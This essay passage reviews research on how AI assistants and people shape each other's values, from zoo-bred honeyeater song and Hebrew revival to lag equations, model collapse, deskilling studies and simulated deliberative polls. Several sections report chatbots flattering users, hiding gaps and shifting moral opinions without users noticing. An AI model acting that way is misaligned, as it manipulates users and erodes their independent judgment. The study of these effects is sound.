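People on both sides of the argument about value models could cite this case. It shows that a captive population can keep something the wild population has lost and perhaps give it back. The four zoo-bred tutors had never lived in the wild, yet they taught the song well. On the other hand, the zoo had gone 25 years without the song, and good recordings failed to restore it. The keepers succeeded only because two males that had learned it in the wild were still alive, and a few years later they might have found none.

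Like the tutor, a language model can respond to a learner and correct mistakes, so the failure of recordings does not show that a model would fail as a teacher. But a model also resembles the loudspeaker, because it can teach a value without ever having to live by it, whereas an adult honeyeater uses his song to win a mate and defend a territory.

The zoo also had to decide which song its birds should learn. They now match wild males recorded between 2015 and 2019, but the wild females they will meet may prefer the shortened song. In the terms used earlier for values, the zoo chose fidelity to the record over fidelity to the present. Appleby and colleagues defend that choice. They see the shortened song as a probable symptom of the population's decline, and they doubt that a breeding programme could keep up with such a fast-changing wild song. They hope a stable model will provide "beneficial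 inertia" against further simplification.

But the "traditional" song is fairly recent too. In recordings made between 1986 and 2011, Blue Mountains males sang longer songs, closer to the one that honeyeaters farther north still sing. The zoo has preserved one stage of a changing tradition, largely because its two wild-born tutors happened to know it. That may be the best choice available, since no living tutor sings the older version. But the zoo's song is a poor guide to what honeyeaters would be singing if their woodland had survived.

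### Captive breeding that worked

Without captivity, some species would have gone extinct. By 1987 only 27 California condors were alive, and biologists had brought all of them into captivity. There are now more than 500, and over half live in the wild. Some of the first birds to be released approached people and perched on buildings. Keepers had raised many of them with hand puppets shaped like adult condors, and later programmes put young birds with real adults before release. The wild condors still depend on human help, mainly because they swallow lead from hunters' ammunition when they feed on carcasses.

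Experienced companions seem to help other species too. Crates and colleagues suggest releasing young zoo-bred birds into the flocks that form after the breeding season, so they can learn from wild adults. They say this approach appears to have done much to save Australia's orange-bellied parrot from extinction. Aplin, Crates and colleagues (2025) report in *Social learning and culture in birds* that the migration success of captive-bred whooping cranes depended on the age of the oldest bird in the flock, but not on how closely the birds were related.

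Breeding more animals does not replace this knowledge. Programmes in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bred thousands of houbara bustards, desert birds that falconers hunt. Yet *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* (Al-Khalaifah and Al-Nasser, 2026) reports that captive-bred birds are often less likely to survive, migrate or avoid predators. Training can restore some of the caution. In an experiment that Aplin and colleagues describe, trainers played alarm calls to captive houbara while showing them a predator. The birds stayed wary afterwards only if the predator was a live fox that threatened them.

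Training with tutors or foxes can't reverse inherited change. Breeders can limit it by using wild parents and keeping the number of captive generations low, though the steelhead results suggest that even one may be too many. After release, selection in the wild may undo some of the change. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance* notes that only some returning hatchery fish breed successfully, and these are likely to be the ones best suited to the river. The population may recover this way, even though many individual fish fail to breed.

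### Hebrew without native speakers

People can recover more from written records than honeyeaters can from songs played through loudspeakers. By about the fourth century, children had stopped learning Hebrew at home. Some 1,500 years later they began to again, and millions of people now speak it as their first language. No other language has been revived to the same extent.

Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist and dictionary-maker, moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools probably did more to revive the language than any one household could. Teachers in the new Jewish farming settlements began to hold lessons in Hebrew, and their pupils spoke it with one another and later with their own children. The language lacked words for many everyday things, so people invented them, including Ben-Yehuda's *milon* (dictionary) and *glida* (ice cream). In a census taken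 during the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language.

This is good evidence against the strictest version of the argument from practice, in which a tradition cannot be revived once nobody living has grown up in it. But Hebrew had always been more than a record. Throughout those centuries, Jews prayed and studied in it and used it for letters, contracts and poems. Merchants and travellers without another common language sometimes spoke it. Each generation of readers learned it from the one before. The practice of conversation had also continued in other languages, such as Yiddish and Russian, so the revivers already knew how to bargain, joke and scold a child before they did so in Hebrew.

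Revived Hebrew differs from ancient Hebrew. The revivers' first languages influenced its pronunciation and grammar, and the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann regards it as a hybrid that should be called Israeli. Many other linguists see more continuity with ancient Hebrew than he does. Speakers seldom need to settle the question, because a language works if people can use it together, whether or not it matches the original.

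### A laser that papers could not build

A working copy of a laser is easier to define. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a design announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970. The laser sends an electrical discharge through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, and the hard part is spreading the discharge evenly before it collapses into a spark. Journals had published descriptions of the design, and the people building it were trained physicists.

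In *The TEA Set* (1974) and later work, Collins reported that no laboratory he studied had built a working laser from published papers alone. Successful builders had all been in contact, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges, with people who had already made one work. Learning from a go-between who knew the theory but had never built the device did not help, and even contact with a successful builder did not always lead to a working laser.

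One reason was that the experts relied on knowledge they were not aware of having. For example, the wire from a capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, but at first nobody realised that its length mattered, so the papers left it out. Physicists who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right by accident. Someone who correctly followed a circuit diagram could still build a laser that failed.

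Some of the difficulty came simply from competition between laboratories, and Collins found that scientists sometimes held information back. Once physicists understood why the wire had to be short, they could write it down for later builders. Knowledge that people can't yet put into words may therefore reach a model's training data later, provided that someone is still practising the skill and discovers what the written account left out.

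## How people and value models change each other over time

Physicists learned why the laser's wire had to be short by continuing to build lasers. A developer who retrains a value model every month likewise depends on people continuing to discover where their values go wrong. If people do this less because they leave more moral decisions to the model, each update could accurately capture opinions that nobody has examined recently.

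### An assistant that keeps up

Tomašev and colleagues describe the relationship between people and their AI assistants with a few equations. Suppose every opinion about how much care adults owe their ageing parents lies on a line from doing everything yourself to leaving it all to professionals. As before, V is what a person values, here their position on the line, and M is their assistant's estimate of V. E is the position that would work best under current conditions. As people live longer and have fewer siblings to share the work, E moves along the line at a steady speed v.

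At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction r (the AI's learning rate) of the way to the person's current view. The person moves a fraction w (their own learning) of the way to E by noticing consequences, for example that the sister who does all the caring is exhausted. They also move a fraction a (the AI's influence) of the way to the assistant's estimate because they rely on its advice. The estimate is always a little out of date, so this influence pulls people back towards what they used to think.

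After a while, the person and the assistant both move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind E. The assistant moves by r times its distance from the person, so it keeps pace only when that distance is v/r. The person's own learning carries them forward by w times their lag, while the assistant drags them back by a times v/r, and the difference must equal v. Solving for the distances gives:

- the person's lag behind E: (a + r)v/(rw)
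- the assistant's lag behind E: (a + r + w)v/(rw)
- the gap between the person and the assistant: v/r

A lag can be read as time, so someone with a lag of 40v holds the view that suited conditions 40 steps ago. The table uses r = 0.1 except where the assistant updates instantly.

| | Person's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (no AI influence), w = 0.05 | 20v | 30v | 10v |
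| a = 0.1, w = 0.05 | 40v | 50v | 10v |
| a = 0.1, w = 0.01 | 200v | 210v | 10v |
| a = 0.1, w = 0.01, instant updating | 100v | 100v | 0 |

With the paper's default settings (a = r = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the assistant doubles the person's lag from 20 steps to 40. If the person then learns much less from consequences, so that w falls to 0.01, the person ends up 200 steps behind and the assistant 210, though the gap between them is still 10v. At this lower w, an assistant that updated instantly would match the person, but the person would still be 100 steps behind, the same as with no assistant.

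Measuring agreement between a person and their assistant therefore cannot reveal this failure, because the formula for the gap does not contain w. A developer who compared the assistant's predictions with its users' answers each month would get the same result whether those users were 40 steps behind or 200. The users would have no reason to complain either. In the equations, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, so at the paper's default speed of change they would use it 99.8% of the time in both cases. Yet the score for how well their own values suit conditions, where 1 is a perfect fit, would fall from 0.99 to 0.73. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it worse by hiding whatever gap does exist between the users and the assistant.

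The model can be extended to show how an assistant might lower w. People increasingly learn about the world through AI summaries, and an assistant may present events in a way that fits its picture of the user. If 80% of what the user learns about conditions is filtered this way, w falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the assistant's influence also grows. The user ends up 240 steps behind, again with a gap of 10v.

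In another extension, institutions adjust to what people value, as when a parliament funds more home care because voters want it. If institutions close 5% of the distance to public opinion at each step, E moves at a third of its outside pace under the default settings, and at an eleventh with w at 0.01. Even someone who could measure lag might then see little wrong, because the institutions would have slowed down along with the people.

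### Remedies within the model

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence whenever its user falls behind changing conditions. In their simulation of a sudden change, the reduced influence let the user adapt, but the assistant's own estimate stayed near the old position and later pulled the user back. The user recovered properly only when the assistant also learned faster during the change. The researchers warn that such rapid adjustments could make real systems swing back and forth.

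A harder problem is that the assistant would have to know how far its user is from E. The paper accepts that developers would need substitute signals but doesn't say which ones. Anyone who could observe E directly would already know the answer people are supposed to be learning. The remedy also works only by changing a and r. Reducing the AI's influence to nothing, or speeding up its learning without limit, lowers the person's lag only to v/w. To lower it further, people have to learn more from consequences themselves.

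Tomašev and colleagues define w only as the pull of feedback from the environment, so reading it as the strength of a society's practices is an interpretation. The interpretation seems reasonable, because siblings who complain and litigants who appeal both tell people that something has gone wrong. But social practices and learning from feedback don't always occur together, since someone living alone can learn from consequences and a town meeting can argue at length without learning anything. Nobody has measured w for any actual human value, so the numbers in the table only illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to make predictions about a particular society.

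The equations also leave out deliberation. The only social influence they include is each person's drift towards the average view of their neighbours. When everyone faces the same conditions, this averaging doesn't change how far the population as a whole lags behind. It does help cancel out individual errors when people experiment a lot on their own.

A bigger assumption is that people's values should be at E. Tomašev and colleagues concede that conditions can also reward harmful values, for example when a country erodes its human rights protections. An assistant that held people to their earlier views might then do good, much as the zoo hoped that its older honeyeater song would resist further simplification. The equations count every lag as harmful, whether people are holding on to a prejudice or a sound principle.

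Finally, assistants in the model can only pull people towards their own past. *AI models inherently alter “human values”*, a forum post, describes the opposite case. Gail has a casual interest in archery, which good video recommendations turn into an obsession, and Gail ends up competing in a tournament. The recommendations changed Gail even though they were accurate when they were made. In experiments, chatbots have also moved people to moral positions they did not hold before.

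### Counting the same opinion twice

A feedback loop can also make people too confident. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine a group of people each estimating a quantity, such as how much homework benefits a ten-year-old. They make their own observations and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. They return to the AI with more confidence than their observations justify, and the AI passes this confidence on to everyone else.

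Whether the loop does lasting damage depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let p be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief and q the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. With n people, the group never settles on the truth if n × p × q is greater than 1. For 100 people, the product passes 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. In numerical tests, groups with a product of 0.9 approached the right answer, while those with 1.1 became certain of a wrong one every time.

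Real groups may be safer than this suggests. The researchers point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, that people check facts, and that AI can learn from sources other than its users. Someone who knew that the AI had learned from them could also allow for the double counting. But a group estimating a quantity can always collect more measurements, and that is harder when the question is what adults owe their parents.

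The researchers also simulated the loop in text. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions on subjects such as population decline, as well as an authority that summarised those opinions and announced the result. In all four debates, the simulated people converged on a view near one extreme. But they were language models told how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about humans.

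Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Software extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, so that concepts on distant branches counted as more diverse than concepts on the same branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

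If people and models reinforce each other, the concepts in users' messages should become less varied. This happened among users of GPT-4, but on the same measure, concepts became more varied among users of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also expected the trend to turn downward whenever a version with more recent human training data replaced an old one, and on the main measure it did at all three replacements they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences such as language and time, they found declines on all six measures of diversity. Only two of these declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

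A new version differs from the old one in ability as well as in training data, so people may have started using it for other jobs. They may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to another. What people ask a chatbot is also a poor measure of what they believe, since someone who requests ten emails about the same church fundraiser has not narrowed their religious beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials. Their study is a reason to run those trials, but it does not establish that chatbots have narrowed anyone's values.

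### Models that learn from models

A model can also become narrower without changing anyone's mind if it learns from text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval builders produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

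Rare views can disappear by chance, just as a seed bank can lose rare variants when it regrows a sample. Later generations cannot recover those views from the model's output. Commercial training sets are much larger than the one in this experiment, but an unusual opinion on a specific moral question may still appear in only a few texts.

When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original human-written articles in every round of training, the models became only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can also avoid collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple case that they solved mathematically, replacing the data made the error grow with every round, while accumulating it kept the error below a fixed limit. Developers rarely throw away their human data,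 so this kind of collapse is unlikely. They also train successfully on large amounts of AI-written mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, but no such check exists for questions like what people owe their parents.

Old human text records what people used to think, including dissenting views, but not what they think now. For that, developers need new text, and its share of the training data acts much like r. If a tenth of each round's data is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model, an otherwise accurate model takes about seven rounds to catch up halfway with a change in public opinion. If the writers took their opinions from the model, though, their new text only repeats what the model already expressed.

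AI systems that learn mainly from one another can fail to track even people who still think for themselves. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who never meet but whose assistants exchange data. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they converged on a shared estimate that stayed a fixed distance from both people, though this gap would at least be visible.

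### Skills that people stop practising

There is now fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people to solve 15 problems with fractions. Some of them could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. This group answered 57% of the last three problems correctly, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

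Part of this difference may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the assistant's help. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. A second experiment with 667 people tested everyone beforehand to avoid this problem, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. The smaller difference was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

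How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though they had done about equally well on the earlier test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later performance was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

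These experiments lasted minutes and mostly show people failing to gain a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which doctors may have lost one. The study looked at colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. The review also mentions an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

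Judging the news is closer to the skills citizens need. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false stories but did not teach them to spot new ones. Over four weeks, they got worse at recognising fake items but not real ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that no comparison group went without AI during that time, so the decline may have had another cause.

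People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. The paper counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Moral reasoning is plausibly such a skill. A driver soon notices arriving at the wrong house, but people who can't reason morally also can't tell when an assistant has misunderstood them.

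### Moral judgment

Evidence that AI weakens moral reasoning itself is thin. Researchers do not seem to have run a direct test, in which some people would take their moral problems to an AI for several months, others would do without, and both groups would then be compared on how well they reasoned unaided. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that the literature on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. A typical example is *Deskilling dilemma*, which warns that clinicians who rely on AI may become less able to notice when its suggestions conflict with a patient's interests. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises the concern that citizens who let AI form their opinions will reason less well for themselves. Both concerns are plausible, especially given the results with fractions, but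 moral reasoning may not decline in the same way, because people also practise it unintentionally in everyday disagreements.

Researchers have shown that AI can change people's moral opinions. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. With some participants, the chatbot argued from rules that nobody should break, and with the others, from whatever would produce the most well-being. Each group moved towards the kind of reasoning its chatbot used, and much of the change remained two weeks later. The study had no group without AI, but practice with the dilemmas alone cannot explain the result, because the two groups moved in different directions.

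The smaller study in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* included neutral conversations for comparison. On a nine-point scale of wrongness, initially lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.7 over two weeks after a chatbot argued for strictness, and initially strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after it argued for leniency. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice, but the researchers report that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence.

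A change of mind can be a sign of good deliberation, depending on whether people respond to the reasons they are given, and experiments disagree on whether they do. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without an argument (a later version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants). The same was true when people thought the advice came from a human moral adviser, and Krügel and colleagues suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found that recordings presented as an AI swayed people more when they included brief reasons. With reasons, the recordings influenced people about as much as six actors who all gave the same answer. Reasons of one or two sentences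 may work mainly by making the AI sound thoughtful.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, most of those who accepted a robot's moral advice soon returned to their original position. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared groups that discussed moral questions with and without an AI teammate. People in groups with a supportive AI backed up their claims better, scoring 0.86 on average against 0.76 in groups without AI. A contrarian AI made no measurable difference. The study measured reasoning while the AI was taking part, so the benefit might not last once the AI is gone.

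Outside the laboratory, few people hand over their moral judgment completely. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand showed the most severe kind of reliance, in which a user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values, but they looked for signs such as regret, which someone who had fully adopted the AI's judgment would not feel. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had written for them, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

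Users gave these riskier conversations more positive ratings than average, so a developer who trained on ratings might encourage them. Flattery has a similar appeal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received franker advice, by 28% when the conversation was hypothetical and 10% when they chatted with the AI themselves. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. These were stated intentions, and the participants may have behaved better in real life. But listening to the other side of a quarrel is one of the main ways people find out they were wrong, so this is perhaps the closest any of the experiments comes to showing that AI makes people less likely to discover their mistakes.

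### Variety of opinion

People who reason well on their own may still end up thinking alike if they all consult the same few models. The clearest evidence comes from creative work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI, and readers rated the resulting stories as better, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Moral opinions might follow the same pattern, though a writer borrowing a plot has less at stake than someone deciding whether to put a parent in a home.

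The equations of Tomašev and colleagues suggest how a written constitution could have this effect. Suppose two communities never talk to each other, and their conditions call for opposite values, +1 and −1. Their assistants give equal weight to the user's values and to a fixed, neutral document from the developer. With the default settings, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5. If people learn less from consequences, so that w is 0.01, they end up at about +0.17 and −0.17. Continual updating does not help here, because the assistants are updated toward the document as well as toward their users.

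How an AI assistant shifts people's views probably depends on its design. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated groups of people using language models. An AI influenced a group most when it tailored its arguments to each person's profile, while a neutral AI drew like-minded groups away from extreme views. That may help when the extreme view is foolish, but a campaign against slavery would once have looked extreme too. The researchers suggest that people may avoid expressing views that clash with their values, and that the language models probably imitate this because their training data contains few examples of people doing otherwise.

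Language models also give less varied answers than the people they imitate. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that when a model answers surveys as members of different social groups, it exaggerates how common each group's main opinion is and sometimes leaves out minority opinions entirely. A developer who had too few human answers and updated a value model with simulated ones would therefore lose some dissenting views, even though the people who hold them could have been asked.

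## Whether models reproduce what deliberation does to people

Researchers can test a stand-in directly by holding a real deliberation, repeating it with models in place of some or all of the participants, and comparing the results. Early experiments were encouraging, partly because the models started with a lot of information about the people they represented.

### Leading a group to the same result

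Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge an agent that speaks for someone by how it changes the group's outcome. They think requiring the exact words that person would have used is too strict, because most differences in wording don't affect what a group decides. Matching each reply separately can also be too lenient, since small errors may build up as a discussion goes on. Instead, the group goes through a procedure once with the real person and once with the agent, and the researchers score how well each result suits the participants. The agent's error is the largest gap between the two scores under any procedure in the set they are studying.

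Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from experiments with the Habermas Machine, in which groups of three to five people in Britain wrote opinions on political questions, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. The machine drafted a statement, participants criticised it, and the machine used their criticisms to write a final statement. Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the criticisms, using agents that were given the 
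participant's opinion on the question, the draft, and what the participant had written about other questions. One participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger of two trained models generated a response that agreed with the draft but said the tax "should not be so severe as to make people leave the country".

When trained agents wrote the criticisms, the final statements scored about as well as those based on criticisms from real people, even when agents replaced the whole group. Agents without the extra training did clearly worse. Giving agents a person's age, income and voting record helped much less than giving them what that person had written on other topics.

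This was easier than representing someone who is absent, because each agent already had the person's opinion on the question. Another model, rather than a human, judged the new statements by estimating how much each participant would have agreed with them.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the definition. Replacing one person's criticism with an agent's made little difference, whichever agent wrote it, apparently because the machine tends to ignore outlying comments. Where one voice has little influence, the group can reach the right result even with a poor representative. In a national referendum, an agent that voted at random would almost never change the outcome, but few people would call it faithful. The scores also rest on the assumption that each participant has one fixed set of preferences, but deliberation may change what a person wants.

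### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a model meant to answer questions as one particular person would. The best-known project began in 2024, when an AI interviewer spent two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money, and repeated the main measures two weeks later. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict. They have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

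The twins matched 72.8% of people's answers to a long-running national survey of social attitudes. People matched only 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so a perfect score was unrealistic. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and a twin given only demographic facts scored 60.4%. The full twins therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well, since removing 80% of the transcript lowered the score of interview-only twins by just over two points.

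The twins' predictions were much worse for the games, in which people decided how much money to share or invest. They were no better than guessing the average choice, and the interviews didn't improve them. Mill's contemporaries would have been hard to predict for the same reason, since they praised charity but watched their neighbours to decide how much to give.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error can hide a failure to capture individuals. A model that gives everyone a typical personality score will rarely be far wrong, but it can't tell one person from another. Most models in that study stayed close to typical scores. Park and colleagues' richer twins did capture individuals, because they agreed with their own person more often than with a simulation that knew nothing about that person.

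Deliberation, however, is supposed to change some of the answers. Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on both the people and their twins, including one on how a person's apparent intentions affect blame. The twins were good at predicting which experiments would have larger effects, but they typically overstated the effects almost fivefold. Someone who used them to forecast a debate might correctly predict the direction of a shift in opinion but greatly overestimate its size.

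### How opinions change

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had time to consider an issue carefully. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give them balanced information and time for discussion, then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often shift substantially and participants' knowledge measurably improves. On complicated policy questions, the views of people from opposing parties may also move closer together.

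One such event, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play those voters, using 13 facts about each voter, such as party, age and income. The models answered questions, read balanced policy briefings, and answered again. Five of the questions were about supporters of the other party, such as whether they were thinking clearly.

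The real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters. Those simulated by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as in the real deliberation, although there is little reason to expect such articles to improve a Democrat's opinion of Republicans. Without this check, a researcher could easily have credited Gemini's improvement to the arguments in the briefings.

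The comparison is a little unfair, because the real voters had met and talked to people from the other party, while the simulated ones mainly read briefings. Personal contact may have caused much of the drop in hostility. That would explain some of the mismatch, but it would also mean reading briefings is a poor substitute for the event.

### Agents that debate each other

Before letting the agents talk, Jang and colleagues checked whether 640 fictional Koreans, simulated with GPT-6-sol, held the same opinions as real Koreans. Each had a life story, and the group was evenly mixed by age, sex, region and education. The team asked them eight policy questions from two national surveys, each with two possible answers.

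On average, the fictional citizens' answers differed from the real public's by 31 percentage points. Almost all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. They were also no better than chance at showing which of two groups, such as young and old, favoured a policy more. Of 110 such comparisons, they got 49 right and 51 wrong, with ten ties. Five other models did no better at this.

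The life stories did not help, since agents given only four demographic facts came equally close. A made-up biography can make an agent sound like an individual, but it contains no information about a real person. Park and colleagues' interviews helped a lot, probably because they contained what real people had said about themselves.

Jang and colleagues then put the agents into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent read everything the others had written and spoke once in each of three rounds. It gave its opinion privately before the debate and after every round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and most evenly split groups ended with a clear majority. AI judges from other companies rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points. A reader of the transcripts would probably have thought the agents were persuading one another.

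To find out, the team repeated the debates, but let each agent see only its own earlier speeches. Each agent still spoke three times. The groups' final splits were nearly the same. For five of the six models, the average number of agents on a given side differed by less than half an agent between the debates and these monologues.

Other agents did have some influence, most clearly on the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's fictional citizens fairly evenly, which was whether environmental policy should rely on penalties or voluntary efforts. But an agent's own words mattered more. When the researchers added one line restating an agent's starting position, GPT-6-sol's agents almost never changed sides, and the other models' agents did so much less often than before.

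People also change their minds on their own, so the monologues don't prove that the agents failed to deliberate. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their views more while absorbing information than during the formal discussion afterwards. Jang and colleagues didn't have people write speeches alone for three rounds, so the sealed monologue has no human comparison. Their control does show that a change of opinion in a simulated debate is weak evidence that the participants influenced one another.

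### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after members had studied the arguments, and after a three-day session. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming construction went from 57.0% to 59.3% and then 59.2%.

These figures leave out people who were undecided, which is why the panel seems to have hardly changed. That group shrank from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. A third of the panel made up their minds, splitting between the two sides in roughly the same proportion as those who already had an opinion.

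Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of survey respondents, whom they selected to match the panel's mix of ages, sexes and initial opinions. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and political party, but not the respondent's opinion of the reactors. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those that chose a side.

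| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

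The agents started between 29% and 89% in favour, and every model ended with a majority for halting, the opposite of the real result. Five of the six models moved towards halting after reading the summaries, while the panel moved slightly the other way. Two models shifted by 18 points during the debate, which barely changed the panel's balance. All six correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their agents still did not reach it.

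The agents usually predicted correctly which of two groups, such as supporters of different parties, was more in favour of the reactors. But they did not accurately predict by how much, and a government deciding whether to finish a power station needs to know whether a majority supports it.

In a further experiment, each agent read an argument against its current position, either unlabelled or with a label naming its source. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn, 93% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. Without a label, 75% did. Only 34% switched when the same words were attributed to an expert, and 18% when they were attributed to another participant. People may also trust a stranger less than an expert, but few would reverse their position because a transcript showed them already having done so. The agents seem to have been trying to stay consistent with the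 text they were given, which would also explain why a one-line reminder kept them from changing position.

Jang and colleagues' test has several limits. Five facts are very little information about a person, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that agents built from long interviews would have started closer to the panel. Three short rounds of text are also much less than a three-day event with expert presentations, questions and moderators. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals. The test also covered only one poll, and another panel might have given a somewhat different result.

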